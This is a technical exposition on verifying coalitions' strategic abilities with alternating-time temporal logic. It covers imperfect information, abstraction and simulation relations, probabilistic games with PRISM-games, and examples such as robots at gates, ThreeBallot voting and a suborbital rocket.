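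The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ also has more than one reading. On the objective reading, it is true at q if A has a joint uniform strategy that guarantees ψ on every outcome from q. On the subjective reading, the same strategy must also guarantee ψ from every state that some member of A cannot tell apart from q. A coalition can have an objective ability without knowing which strategy to use.

### The gate in the dark

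Now suppose the robots cannot see which gate is open. "Left open" and "right open" look the same to both robots, but they recognize every other state. Under a memoryless uniform strategy, each robot makes the same choice in these two states.

| Robots' choice | At "left open" | At "right open" |
|---|---|---|
| both left | through | jam |
| both right | jam | through |
| one left, one right | jam | jam |

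Each open-gate state has a winning joint action, but no row wins in both columns. Agent 3 decides which column applies, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through is false at "start". Perfect recall doesn't help, because the histories leading to the two states also look the same to the robots. They can't force a win here, just as they can't in the altered game where agent 3 opens a gate at the moment they choose.

The formula is objectively true at "left open", since "both left" works from that state, but subjectively false, since the same plan would also have to work from "right open".

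The robots can still get through in the three-state model from the second section, because agent 3 leads the play to "open", where the robots' only action, "go", leads to "through". The concrete game also still {1,2}-simulates the model, because the definition of alternating simulation does not depend on what agents see. The earlier proof of ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through can therefore be repeated unchanged, but its conclusion is now false.

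The problem is the second condition of the definition, which requires every joint action a of the coalition at s to have a matching joint action a′ at s′. The choice of a′ may depend on the pair (s, s′). For example, "go" is matched by both robots picking left when "open" is paired with "left open", and by both picking right when "open" is paired with "right open". To follow the abstract strategy, the robots would have to know which pair they are in.

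### Why working backwards fails

The backward computation relies on the equation

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p ≡ p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p.

In the dark gate game, the equation fails on the objective reading. The robots have the ability at "left open" and at "right open", and every move from "start" leads to one of these, so the right side is true at "start" even though the left side is false. An algorithm based on the equation adds "left open" because of one joint action and "right open" because of another, without checking whether the robots could play both.

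The subjective reading removes this counterexample, but the equation still fails. If the memoryless robots at the window see that the left gate is open, they know that the strategy "left in the corridor" works. If they see that the right gate is open, they know that "right in the corridor" works. So the right side of the equation is true at the start, before agent 3 has opened a gate. The left side is false because no single memoryless strategy works in both cases.

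Belardinelli and Lomuscio point out that the alternating μ-calculus cannot express the ATL operators when agents do not see the whole state, so Ball and Kupferman's method does not apply.

### The cost of hidden information

For memoryless strategies, the problem remains decidable because a finite system has only finitely many of them. To check one strategic operator, an algorithm can guess an action for each coalition member in each class of states that look the same to that member. After that, only the opponents have choices left, and the algorithm can check all remaining runs in polynomial time, so the question for a single operator is in NP. A formula can nest and negate such operators, and the whole problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. When agents see the whole state, the problem can be solved in linear time.

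Model checking is undecidable when agents have perfect recall. The proof turns a Turing machine into a game where two agents' ability to avoid an error state forever depends on whether the machine halts. This proof needs two agents with different views of the state. For a single agent's ability, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, as Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski note in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*.

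These results assume an explicit list of states. He and colleagues worked out the complexity for memoryless strategies when the input is a succinct description, in which Boolean formulas define the states and transitions.

| Logic | Explicit, objective | Explicit, subjective | Succinct, objective | Succinct, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL with only "next" | P | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
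| ATL | Δ₂ᵖ | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |
| ATL\* | PSPACE | PSPACE | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |

P^NEXP contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle for NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). Because a succinct description can define exponentially many states, a uniform strategy can be an exponentially long table. To prove the upper bound, He and colleagues write out the whole system, work from the innermost subformulas outwards, and query an NP oracle once per state for each strategic operator.

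The result corrects an earlier claim of NEXP-completeness for ATL and ATL\* on the objective reading. A formula may require that a uniform strategy exists or that none exists, and one nondeterministic guess can confirm only the first.

The first row shows that the choice of reading can greatly affect how hard the problem is. On the objective reading, a one-step strategy has to work from only one state, so uniformity rules out no strategies and the problem is as easy as when agents see the whole state. On the subjective reading, the strategy has to work from every state that any member of the coalition considers possible, and for succinct systems this one-step problem is already as hard as the whole of ATL\*.

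### Abstracting one agent at a time

Belardinelli and Lomuscio avoid the mistake with "go" by merging each agent's states instead of the states of the whole system. In their models, a global state consists of one local state per agent. A memoryless strategy maps an agent's local states to actions, so it is uniform by construction.

If we merge local states of a coalition member, the member sees less in the abstract model. Its abstract strategy picks one action for each group of local states, and the member can follow this strategy in the concrete system because it always knows its own local state. Merging an opponent's local states does not change what the coalition members see.

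The example is a controller that lets two trains, T₀ and T₁, into a tunnel one at a time. A train is away, waiting or in the tunnel. The controller's state consists of a light that is green or red, the number of waiting trains, and a counter for each train's entries. If both trains are waiting, the controller admits the one with the lower count, or either one if the counts are equal. The counters have no upper limit, so the system has infinitely many states.

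To find out what T₀ can do alone, Belardinelli and Lomuscio abstract only the controller. They replace its two counters, c₀ and c₁, with a record of whether c₀ is less than, equal to or greater than c₁. The abstract controller has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 local states, and the whole model has 3 × 3 × 18 = 162 states.

The controller is an opponent here, and its may- and must-transitions between merged local states follow the rule from the third section. If T₀ enters when c₀ < c₁, c₀ can be either less than or equal to c₁ afterwards, so there are two may-transitions and no must-transition. If T₀ enters when the counts are equal, c₀ is always greater afterwards, so there is a must-transition.

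The rule for transitions is the opposite for merged coalition members. A proof must allow for every transition that at least one of the merged states has, because a local transition describes what happens to a member after everyone has acted, and the member does not control which of the merged states it is in.

Actions need the opposite treatment, since a member can rely on an action only if it is available in every merged state. But the published definition includes every action that is available in at least one of them. If we merged "battery charged" with "battery flat", a proof of a robot's ability could rely on the robot driving with a flat battery. The construction is safe if merged states allow the same actions. The tunnel example avoids the problem because it merges no states of a train.

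Belardinelli and Lomuscio worked through the example by hand, without a tool. They judge that T₀ can keep returning to the tunnel,

⟨⟨T₀⟩⟩G ⟨⟨T₀⟩⟩F in-tunnel₀,

by always requesting entry again. But the protocol as printed lets the controller signal either train unless both are waiting. If T₀ waits alone, the controller can signal the absent T₁ forever, and T₀ never enters. This stalling move works for all values of the counters, so it is a must-transition in the abstract model, and the 162 states are enough to refute the formula.

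The preservation theorem covers only formulas that name a single coalition, so it does not cover one of the paper's examples, which states that whenever the counts are equal, T₀ and the controller can act so that T₁ can then make the counts equal again. In that formula, the controller belongs to the first coalition and is an opponent of the second.

### Approximating by a model with full sight

When agents have perfect recall, no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, but a sound method can still give an answer in many. Belardinelli and colleagues developed such a method between 2019 and 2023, using the objective reading. They replace the system with a smaller one in which every agent sees the whole state, and then use ordinary ATL algorithms.

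The method puts two states in the same group if they are linked by a chain of states in which each consecutive pair looks the same to at least one member of the coalition. Logicians call this the common-knowledge relation. Any state that a member cannot tell apart from the current one is in the same group, so every member always knows the current group. A strategy that depends only on the sequence of groups is therefore uniform for every member.

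The abstract model has one state per group and keeps the concrete action names. It has may- and must-transitions as before, and a formula can be true, false or unknown in it. Checking a formula takes polynomial time for ATL and doubly exponential time for ATL\*. For formulas that name one coalition, a result of true or false also holds in the concrete system.

In the dark gate game, the method groups "left open" and "right open" together. This gives the merged gate with fixed action names from the third section, where ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through is unknown. The refinement loop of the fourth section would split the group and return "true", which is wrong for robots that can't see the gate. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore restrict splitting. Two states must stay together if some coalition member can't tell them apart and takes the same action on the way into both. Robots 1 and 2 both wait while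 agent 3 opens a gate, so the two states stay together and the answer remains "unknown".

A junction with two trains and a controller shows when a split is safe. Each of the three picks left or right, and the coalition consists of train 1 and the controller. If these two agree, there are four possible states: left or right, each with or without train 2. Train 1 does not see what train 2 picked. The controller cannot tell "left without train 2" from "right without train 2". The chain

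left with train 2 – left without – right without – right with train 2

puts all four states into one group. The coalition wants to agree on left and then confirm the choice before returning to the start. In the merged group, "agreed on left" is unknown, and so is the formula.

Train 1 picks left on the way into both "left" states, so these must stay linked, and so must the two "right" states. The link in the middle can be removed, because the controller picks left on the way into one of the states it joins and right on the way into the other. Under any given strategy, the controller reaches only one of them, so it never has to act differently in two states that look the same. After the split, the formula is true.

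In the 2019 version, someone had to supply the state to split. Belardinelli and Malvone showed how to find it in *A Three-valued Approach to Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*. They build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which the temporal goal is unknown. Automata for ordinary temporal logic track sets of formulas that contain either a formula or its negation, but the sets in this automaton may contain neither. The algorithm combines the automaton with the abstract model to produce a run with an unknown value, then follows that run to the label or strategic subformula responsible for the unknown value.

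Unlike the loop for agents with full sight, this one can end with "unknown", even for a finite system.

The experiments provide more evidence about the approximation than about refinement. Belardinelli and colleagues first generated random models, but checking most of these gave a definite answer at once. They then produced 7,000 models by adding random states and transitions to the junction example, and found that the running time grew roughly quadratically with the number of states.

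They also compared their method with an earlier method that keeps the agents' view unchanged and limits how many past states they remember. The test case was a vote with a coercer who may demand proof of how people voted, wait for some steps, and then punish them. The formula states that the voters can together ensure that the coercer punishes exactly those who withhold proof.

| Voters | Waiting steps | Limited memory | Full-sight approximation |
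|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.8 to 18.1 s | 135 s |
| 2 | 10 | over 2 hours | 144 s |
| 3 | 6 | 7.7 to 1,503 s | 3,508 s |
| 3 | 10 | over 2 hours | 3,915 s |

The ranges are for memory limits from 7 to 13 states. Both methods found the formula false wherever both finished here. Limiting memory is faster when the coercer waits only briefly, but the user has to guess a sufficient limit. For example, with eight waiting steps, a limit of 7 gave "unknown".

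The full-sight approximation never needed to refine its model for this formula. To test refinement on the voting example, Belardinelli and colleagues used a different formula and changed which states the coercer could not tell apart, so there is little evidence of how often the splitting rule settles questions people ask in practice. But on the junction example, the rule produced an answer where the memory-limited method returned "unknown".

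### Matching strategies instead of actions

Both methods so far construct an abstract model in a fixed way. To justify a model that someone has designed by hand, we need a relation that takes the place of alternating simulation. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* defines one for agents with perfect recall. It relates histories of the abstract model M to histories of the concrete system C. Let the neighbourhood of a history be all the histories that a chain connects to it, where each history looks the same as the next to some member of A. If h in M and h′ in C are related, three conditions must hold:

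1. The last states of h and h′ have the same label.
2. If some member of A cannot tell h′ from k′, there is a history k in M that the same member cannot tell from h, and k is related to k′.
3. A fixed rule, called a strategy simulator, translates every uniform strategy for A on the neighbourhood of h into one on the neighbourhood of h′. For all related histories k and k′ in these neighbourhoods, every next step from k′ under the translated strategy leads to a history related to some next step from k under the original one.

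The third condition reverses the order of choices that caused the problem in the gate example. The translation is chosen first and must work for every pair in the neighbourhood, whereas alternating simulation allows a different matching action for each pair. In the dark gate game, "go" would have to translate into a single row of the table of choices. Every row leads to "jam" from at least one of the two states, and M has no "jam" state to match, so the relation correctly fails.

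An example from the same paper shows why we must compare states along whole chains, not only states that look the same to one member. Two people want to meet at 3 pm Greenwich time or an hour later. Person 1 does not know whether they are in Paris or London, and person 2 does not know whether it is winter or summer. Person 1 can go now or wait an hour. Person 2 can go at 3 pm or 4 pm local time.

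| Where and when | Choices that lead to a meeting | Who confuses it with another row |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, winter | now and 4 pm | person 1, with London in winter |
| London, winter | now and 3 pm, or wait and 4 pm | both |
| London, summer | now and 4 pm | person 2, with London in winter |

Under the subjective reading, the pair can meet in Paris in winter. Person 1 goes now, and person 2 goes at 4 pm in Paris but would go at 3 pm in a London winter. This plan works in both places that person 1 considers possible. But in a London winter, person 2 could not rule out summer, when going at 3 pm would fail, so person 1 has no good reason to expect person 2 to follow the plan there.

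The common-knowledge reading rules out such plans by requiring one strategy to succeed throughout the neighbourhood. No strategy does so here. In a London summer, person 2 must choose 4 pm, so person 1 would have to wait in a London winter, and waiting fails in Paris.

If two systems are related in this way in both directions, they satisfy the same ATL\* formulas about A on the objective, subjective and common-knowledge readings. Conversely, on the common-knowledge reading, two systems that satisfy the same ATL formulas are bisimilar if the logic also has an operator for "in the previous state". On the other two readings, two systems can satisfy the same formulas without being bisimilar.

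The proof of the converse uses a game with two players on each side. One player on each side chooses strategies for the coalition and sees only the current neighbourhoods. The other sees everything and matches individual histories. A single player could not do both, because matching histories requires the information that a uniform strategy must not use. Exactly one side always has a winning strategy in this game, whereas in games with hidden information often neither side does.

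No algorithm can decide whether two finite systems are bisimilar in this sense. The proof compares the Turing-machine game with a simple game in which the two agents can always avoid the error. According to *(Bi)simulations for Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, 2017), the question is in PSPACE for a memoryless version of the relation.

That early memoryless version has a gap. It allows one concrete neighbourhood to match two abstract ones, with a different translation for each, but a memoryless agent cannot switch between translations when it returns to the same state. The second section gave an example, in which an agent had to stay in a state for one step and then leave. Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues later corrected this early relation.

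### The ThreeBallot voting protocol

The main application of these relations is ThreeBallot, a protocol for secret voting on paper without cryptography. Each voter fills in a sheet with three parts. To vote for a candidate, the voter marks that candidate's row on two of the parts and every other row on one. All three parts go into the ballot box, and the voter keeps a copy of one. The authority publishes all the parts, so voters can check that the part they copied is included. Since every voter marks every row at least once, each candidate's total is the number of marks in that candidate's row minus the number of voters.

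The property to check is whether an attacker has a strategy for finding out how someone voted. ATL can express knowledge on the subjective reading. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(φ U φ) then means that agent a knows φ, because the strategy must succeed from every state that a considers possible, and φ U φ is true only if φ is already true.

Belardinelli compares three models that are bisimilar for the attacker. In the full model, voters can spread their marks over the three parts in any valid way. The second model fixes one arrangement for each vote. In the third, the system counts the votes directly instead of copying the parts to the public board. Each table cell gives the number of states and the checking time.

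| Voters, candidates | Any arrangement | One arrangement | Direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 3.5 million, 0.9 s | 196,388, 0.4 s | 4,406, 0.2 s |
| 3, 2 | 14.7 billion, 7.8 s | 192 million, 3.4 s | 39,201, 0.7 s |
| 4, 2 | no result | 226 billion, 823 s | 3.1 million, 2.4 s |
| 3, 3 | no result | 104 billion, 4,808 s | 3.8 million, 4.3 s |

With direct counting, the checker also handled five voters and two candidates in 17 seconds. Unlike most of the experiments in the previous section, this one concerns a genuine strategic ability under hidden information. But five voters is small for an election, and someone had to design the smaller models and prove by hand that they are bisimilar to the full one.

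### Checking the members separately

Mikulski and colleagues use assume-guarantee reasoning, which divides the system instead of shrinking it. They check each member of the coalition together with an assumption, a small automaton that describes how the rest of the system may behave. They must then show that the other agents behave as assumed when they follow their own strategies.

The running example is another tunnel, where a controller turns the light green for one train at a time. The goal is a joint strategy under which two trains each visit the tunnel infinitely often. One solution is for each train to rejoin the queue only when the light is green for the other, so they alternate. To check train 1 separately, we can assume the light turns green for it infinitely often. We represent this assumption as an automaton with three states: red, green for train 1 and green for train 2.

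The saving grows with the number of trains. Each train has three local states, and a controller for n trains has n + 1. With twenty trains, the joint system can have 3²⁰ × 21 states, or about 73 billion, while one train together with an automaton the size of the controller has at most 63.

Mikulski and colleagues give two schemes of this kind. The simpler one is sound but cannot prove every true property. The other is both sound and complete but needs more complicated assumptions. Both apply to agents that act asynchronously and to formulas without "next", mainly those with a single strategic operator at the front.

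Both schemes are sound with or without memory. For a coalition with perfect recall, they replace one undecidable problem with several EXPTIME-complete checks of individual agents. The undecidability remains, because someone still has to find assumptions that make these checks succeed.

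## Probabilistic games and probabilistic alternating simulation

So far, a coalition has been able to achieve a goal only if it has a strategy that works on every outcome. A strategy that works 999 times out of 1,000 does not qualify. Agents also have no reason to act at random under this definition, although flipping a coin is sometimes the best they can do. We now add probabilities to the transitions and the strategies, and ask what probability of achieving its goal a coalition can guarantee. We again assume that all agents see the current state.

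### Games with chance

In a probabilistic game structure, the transition function δ maps a state and a joint action to a probability distribution over next states, rather than to a single next state. A concurrent game structure is the special case in which every distribution assigns probability 1 to one state.

A strategy now maps each history to a mixed action, a probability distribution over the actions available to the agent. The agents draw their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the probabilities of its individual actions. Once every agent has a strategy, we can compute the probability that a run satisfies a temporal property.

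Probabilistic ATL (PATL) adds a probability bound to the strategic operator. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥α ψ is true at a state q if A has a joint strategy such that, for every joint strategy of the other agents, a run from q satisfies ψ with probability at least α. The bound can also be strict, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩>α ψ. "Until" can have a step limit, so F≤k φ means "φ within k steps".

The order of the quantifiers is the same as in ATL. The opponents may know the coalition's strategy, including its probabilities, but not which actions it will randomly select. They gain nothing by randomizing their own replies, because a mix of replies cannot hurt the coalition more than the worst reply in the mix.

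### Two robots and a coin

We return to the version of the gate game in which agent 3 opens a gate at the same moment as the robots choose. No pair of choices works for both gates, so no deterministic strategy guarantees the robots a positive probability of getting through.

Now suppose the robots share a fair coin that agent 3 cannot see. They both pick left on heads and both pick right on tails. Whichever gate agent 3 opens, they get through with probability 1/2. They cannot do better, because if agent 3 chooses the gate by flipping its own fair coin, every joint action of the robots fails at least half the time.

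If each robot has only its own coin, let robot 1 pick left with probability x and robot 2 with probability y. They get through with probability xy if the left gate opens and (1 − x)(1 − y) if the right gate opens, and agent 3 can choose the smaller of the two. The product of these two numbers is

x(1 − x) · y(1 − y) ≤ 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16,

so the smaller one is at most 1/4. Two fair coins achieve 1/4, so this is the best guarantee.

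| Robots' randomness | Guarantee for two robots | Guarantee for twenty robots |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| one shared coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| independent coins | 1/4 | 1/1,048,576 |

In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) analyse a family of one-round games that includes this one. A team of k members wins if all of them pick the same one of m options as their adversary. The team can guarantee a 1/m chance of winning with shared randomness and 1/mᵏ without it, a ratio of mᵏ⁻¹. They also prove that this is the largest possible ratio for one-round games with k team members, m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1.

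### Who gave the robots a shared coin?

Zhang and Pang's definition of PATL multiplies the members' probabilities, so their coins are independent. ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩≥1/2 F through is therefore false at "start", and the highest bound that makes the formula true is 1/4. But when Zhang and Pang discuss model checking, they merge the coalition into a single protagonist with the four actions left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. This player can put probability 1/2 on left-left and 1/2 on right-right, which is equivalent to sharing a coin and makes the formula true.

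The PRISM-games model checker also merges each coalition into a single player, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*. The same paper gives an example in which two players share a fair coin and produce behaviour that no pair of independent strategies can reproduce.

Merging is correct if the real agents share randomness that their opponents cannot see, such as a secret random seed. Otherwise the checker can overstate what the agents can guarantee, by a factor of 2 for our two robots and 524,288 for twenty. This error always favours the coalition, so the checker can wrongly prove that the coalition has an ability but cannot wrongly refute it.

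The reason for merging is computational. With shared randomness, the best guarantee in a one-round game can be found by solving a linear program. With independent coins, the members' probabilities are multiplied, so the problem is no longer linear. Basilico and colleagues cite proofs that this problem is FNP-hard, even for a fixed number of players, and that the best probabilities can be irrational.

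Basilico and colleagues also give a fast way to turn a shared-coin strategy into an independent one. One member keeps the overall probabilities of its own actions, and each of the others picks uniformly among the actions it might have used. The new strategy guarantees at least 1/mᵏ⁻¹ of the original value, which is exactly what the robots get. In their experiments with randomly generated games, the loss is usually much smaller. For teams of two, the average ratio between the shared-coin and independent guarantees falls to about 1.15 as the number of actions grows. The gate game is a worst case because the robots' whole task is to coordinate.

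Independent coins also break a rule that holds between two single players. If one player can guarantee ψ with probability up to v, the other can guarantee ¬ψ with probability up to 1 − v. With a shared coin, the robots can guarantee "through" and agent 3 can guarantee "jam", each with probability 1/2. With independent coins, agent 3 can still guarantee at most 1/2, but the robots can guarantee only 1/4, so the two probabilities add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

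### Lifting a relation to distributions

Alternating simulation compares the next states of two games. When the next state is random, we have to compare distributions instead, so we need to extend a relation between states to one between distributions.

Let R be a relation between two sets of states S and T, and let Δ and Θ be distributions over S and T. The lifting of R relates Δ to Θ if there is a weight function w, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (s, t), such that

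- for every s, the weights w(s, t) add up to Δ(s);
- for every t, the weights w(s, t) add up to Θ(t);
- w(s, t) is positive only if R contains (s, t).

We can think of w as a plan for moving probability from S to T along the pairs in R, with nothing left over on either side.

*Characterising Probabilistic Alternating Simulation for Concurrent Games* (Zhang and Pang, 2019) illustrates this with an example from Roberto Segala's doctoral thesis. Δ gives probability 1/2 to each of s₁ and s₂, and Θ gives 1/3 to each of t₁, t₂ and t₃. R relates s₁ to t₁ and t₂, and s₂ to t₂ and t₃.

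| | t₁ (1/3) | t₂ (1/3) | t₃ (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ (1/2) | 1/3 | 1/6 | not in R |
| s₂ (1/2) | not in R | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each row adds up to 1/2 and each column to 1/3, so the lifting relates Δ to Θ. No other weights would work. R relates only s₁ to t₁, so the pair (s₁, t₁) must have weight 1/3, which leaves 1/6 of the probability of s₁ for t₂. If R did not relate s₁ to t₂, we could not assign this 1/6, and the lifting would not relate Δ to Θ.

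### Probabilistic alternating simulation

Let M be the abstract model and C the concrete system, both of them now probabilistic game structures. A relation H between their states is a probabilistic A-simulation from M to C if every pair (s, s′) in H meets two conditions:

1. The states s and s′ have the same label.
2. For every mixed action of A at s, there is a mixed action of A at s′ such that, for every mixed action of the other agents at s′, there is a mixed action of the other agents at s for which the lifting of H relates the resulting distribution in M to the one in C.

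This is the definition of A-simulation with actions replaced by mixed actions and H replaced by its lifting. Zhang and Pang state it for two players, one on each side.

For the gate with simultaneous choices, we can build a model M in which nobody has a choice. Its "start" leads to "through" or "jam" with probability 1/2 each. In C, the robots match the only action at "start" by flipping their shared coin. Whatever agent 3 does, the next state is "through" or "jam" with probability 1/2 each. The weight function puts 1/2 on the pair of "through" states and 1/2 on the pair of "jam" states. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩≥1/2 F through is true in M and therefore in C. The same three states work for twenty robots with a shared coin. If two robots have only their own coins, the probabilities in M must be 1/4 and 3/4.

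Zhang and Pang also define a weaker relation, probabilistic alternating forward simulation, which pairs a state of M with a distribution over the states of C. It is useful when a random choice happens earlier in C than in M. Suppose in M the play goes from "start" to a room where a fair coin flip leads to "heads" or "tails". In C, the flip happens at "start" and leads to one of two rooms with the same label. One room always leads to "heads" and the other to "tails".

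Neither room in C can produce both results, so neither simulates the room in M on its own. A forward simulation can pair the room in M with the even distribution over the two rooms in C, and the next distributions then match. Every probabilistic A-simulation is also a forward simulation, in which each distribution puts all its weight on one state.

### Which formulas carry over

Probabilistic A-simulation preserves the formulas of this fragment of PATL:

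φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⋈α X φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⋈α (φ U≤k φ) | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩>α (φ U φ),

where ⋈ is either ≥ or >, and k is a finite number of steps. As before, negation may appear only in front of propositions.

Zhang and Pang print a larger fragment, which also allows strategic operators for subsets of A, including the empty coalition, but the relation does not preserve these operators. The three-state model of the original gate game, in which the robots can only "go", is a counterexample. Every run of that model reaches "through", so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩≥1 F≤2 through is true there. The formula is false in the gate game, where the robots can disagree, even though the gate game {1,2}-simulates the model.

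Their theorem also claims that forward simulation preserves the whole fragment, and the two coin games show that this fails for nested formulas. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥1 X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥1/2 X heads

is true in M, where the play is certain to enter a room with an even chance of "heads". In C, the play enters such a room only half the time, because the other room always leads to "tails". Forward simulation keeps the average over the two rooms and loses what is true in each. It is still enough for a requirement with a single strategic operator at the front.

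Unlimited "until" needs the strict bound because a coalition may be able to get as close as it likes to a probability without reaching it. In Zhang and Pang's example, which we can picture as a snowball fight, a runner wants to get home past a thrower who has one snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs, and the thrower throws or holds.

| | Thrower throws | Thrower holds |
|---|---|---|
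| Runner hides | runner gets home | another round |
| Runner runs | runner is hit | runner gets home |

If the runner runs with a small probability ε in each round, a throw hits with probability ε. If the thrower never throws, the runner eventually runs and gets home. This strategy therefore guarantees getting home with probability at least 1 − ε, but no strategy guarantees probability 1. If the runner never runs, the thrower can hold forever, and if the runner might run in some round, the thrower can wait for that round and throw then. So ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩>α F home is true for every α below 1, while ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩≥1 F home is false.

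The preservation proof is by induction on the formula, and unlimited "until" is the interesting case. Suppose A has a strategy F in M that makes φ U χ true with probability greater than α. Let G′ be an optimal strategy for A's opponents in C. We construct a play of both games round by round:

1. F gives a mixed action for A in M, and condition 2 gives a matching one in C.
2. G′ gives the opponents' reply in C, and condition 2 gives a matching reply in M.
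3. The lifting of H relates the new distributions, and the next round starts from them.

The weight function pairs each portion of probability in M with an equal portion in C at a related state. By the induction hypothesis, φ and χ are true at the state in C if they are true at the related state in M, so the probability of φ U χ in C is also greater than α.

However, A's strategy in C may depend on G′, so we have shown only that A can exceed α against its opponents' best strategy. To conclude that a single strategy of A exceeds α against every opposing strategy, Zhang and Pang use the law that the two sides' guarantees add up to 1. As we saw, this law fails for independent coins, so their proof covers a coalition of several agents only if its members share a coin.

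The proof also shows why the fragment has no operator for "always". To make ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥α G φ false, the opponents must reach a state where φ is false. Like the runner, they may have no optimal strategy for this, and then the proof has no G′ to start from.

### A logic that matches the relation exactly

For ordinary alternating simulation, the preserved fragment of ATL also detects every failure of the relation. To get such a match with probabilities, Zhang and Pang introduced a new logic in 2019, whose formulas are true or false of distributions instead of states:

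- A proposition, or its negation, is true of a distribution if it is true in every state with positive probability.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true if A has a mixed action such that φ is true of the next distribution, whatever mixed action the others choose.
- [α, φ] ⊕ [1 − α, χ] is true if the distribution splits into a part of weight α where φ is true and a part of weight 1 − α where χ is true.
- [φ] ⊕ [χ] is true if there is such a split with any weights.

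The logic also has "and" and "or", which can join infinitely many formulas.

We can express "φ has probability at least α" as [α, φ] ⊕ [1 − α, true]. The logic can also describe several parts of a distribution at once. Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a p-state with probability 1/2, the other leads to a q-state with probability 1/2, and both otherwise lead to a state where neither p nor q is true. The agent satisfies both ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥1/2 X p and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥1/2 X q, but with different actions. It does not satisfy ⟨⟨a⟩⟩([1/2, p] ⊕ [1/2, q]), because no mixture of its actions puts more than half the weight on p and q together.

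Zhang and Pang proved that a state t simulates a state s if and only if every formula of this logic that is true at s is also true at t. For the harder direction, they write a formula that describes what A can enforce from s in n steps. For every mixed action of A, it has one conjunct of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩([φ₁] ⊕ [φ₂] ⊕ ...), where each φᵢ describes the distribution that results from one action of the opponents. The formula must leave the weights open because the opponents may mix their actions in any proportion.

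Adding the operators μ and ν gives a logic that can express goals without a step limit and still matches the relation exactly. But it cannot express ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥1 F p, reaching p with probability 1. The closest formula is μZ.(p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Z), which requires all the probability to be on p-states after some finite number of steps. For example, suppose a state leads to a p-state with probability 1/2 and otherwise back to itself. After n steps, the probability on p-states is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. This approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the formula is false although the play reaches p with probability 1. For each α below 1, the logic can express that the probability on p-states will reach α.

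### How a checker computes the probabilities

PRISM-games solves these games with a probabilistic version of the backward computation for ATL. As Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, describe it, the tool keeps an estimate for each state of the probability that the coalition can guarantee the goal. Goal states start at 1 and all other states at 0. In each iteration, the tool solves a one-round game at every state. The game is a matrix with a row for each joint action i of the coalition and a column for each joint action j of the opponents. The entry zᵢⱼ is the average of the old estimates over the next states. The new estimate is the largest v for which there are probabilities xᵢ with

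Σᵢ xᵢ zᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j, xᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ xᵢ = 1.

This is a linear program. For the gate with simultaneous choices, the row for left-left is (1, 0), the row for right-right is (0, 1), and the other two rows are (0, 0). The conditions require left-left and right-right each to have probability at least v, so v is 1/2. This formulation relies on the shared coin, because the variables xᵢ are probabilities of joint actions.

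The probabilities xᵢ also give the coalition a strategy. In the 2022 overview, three users share a radio channel on which simultaneous messages can collide. One user wants to send a packet before a deadline, whatever the other two do. At first, the computed strategy picks the sending time at random, so that the others can't cause a collision on purpose. It becomes deterministic once the others have sent their packets or the deadline is close.

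For goals with a step limit k, the result is exact after k iterations. Without a limit, the estimates rise towards the true value and the tool stops when they hardly change. The snowball fight shows what can go wrong. If the current estimate at the start is v, the matrix has the rows (1, v) for hiding and (0, 1) for running, and its solution is 1/(2 − v). Starting from 0, the estimates are

0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, ...

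and after n iterations the estimate is n/(n + 1). If the tool stops when the change falls below one in a million, it stops after about 1,000 iterations with an estimate of 0.999. The true value is 1, so the error is a thousand times as large as the threshold.

Apart from rounding errors, the estimates never exceed the true value, so if the tool confirms a guarantee, a coalition with a shared coin can enforce it. A refutation may be wrong. For example, the tool would wrongly report that the runner cannot get home with probability greater than 0.9995. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, point out that the usual stopping rule does not guarantee precision, and develop a bounded version of the method that does. This version also computes upper estimates, so the error is at most the gap between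 the upper and lower estimates.

### A rocket with 11,210 states

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk et al., 2025) applies probabilistic ATL to Perun, an 11.5-metre suborbital rocket built by the Polish company SpaceForest. A state records the time since launch and the rocket's speed, position and orientation. A state is good if the rocket is close enough to its planned trajectory. The rocket can keep its engine running or switch it off. The transition probabilities are relative frequencies from test flights and a simulator.

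The first property is that the rocket can finish in a good state with probability at least α:

⟨⟨rocket⟩⟩≥α F (good ∧ finish).

Kurpiewski and colleagues checked it for three values of α on models with different time steps. These are the results when the rocket sees the whole state.

| Time step | States | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1,102 | true | true | false | 4 to 6 s |
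| 0.5 s | 2,209 | true | false | false | 60 to 77 s |
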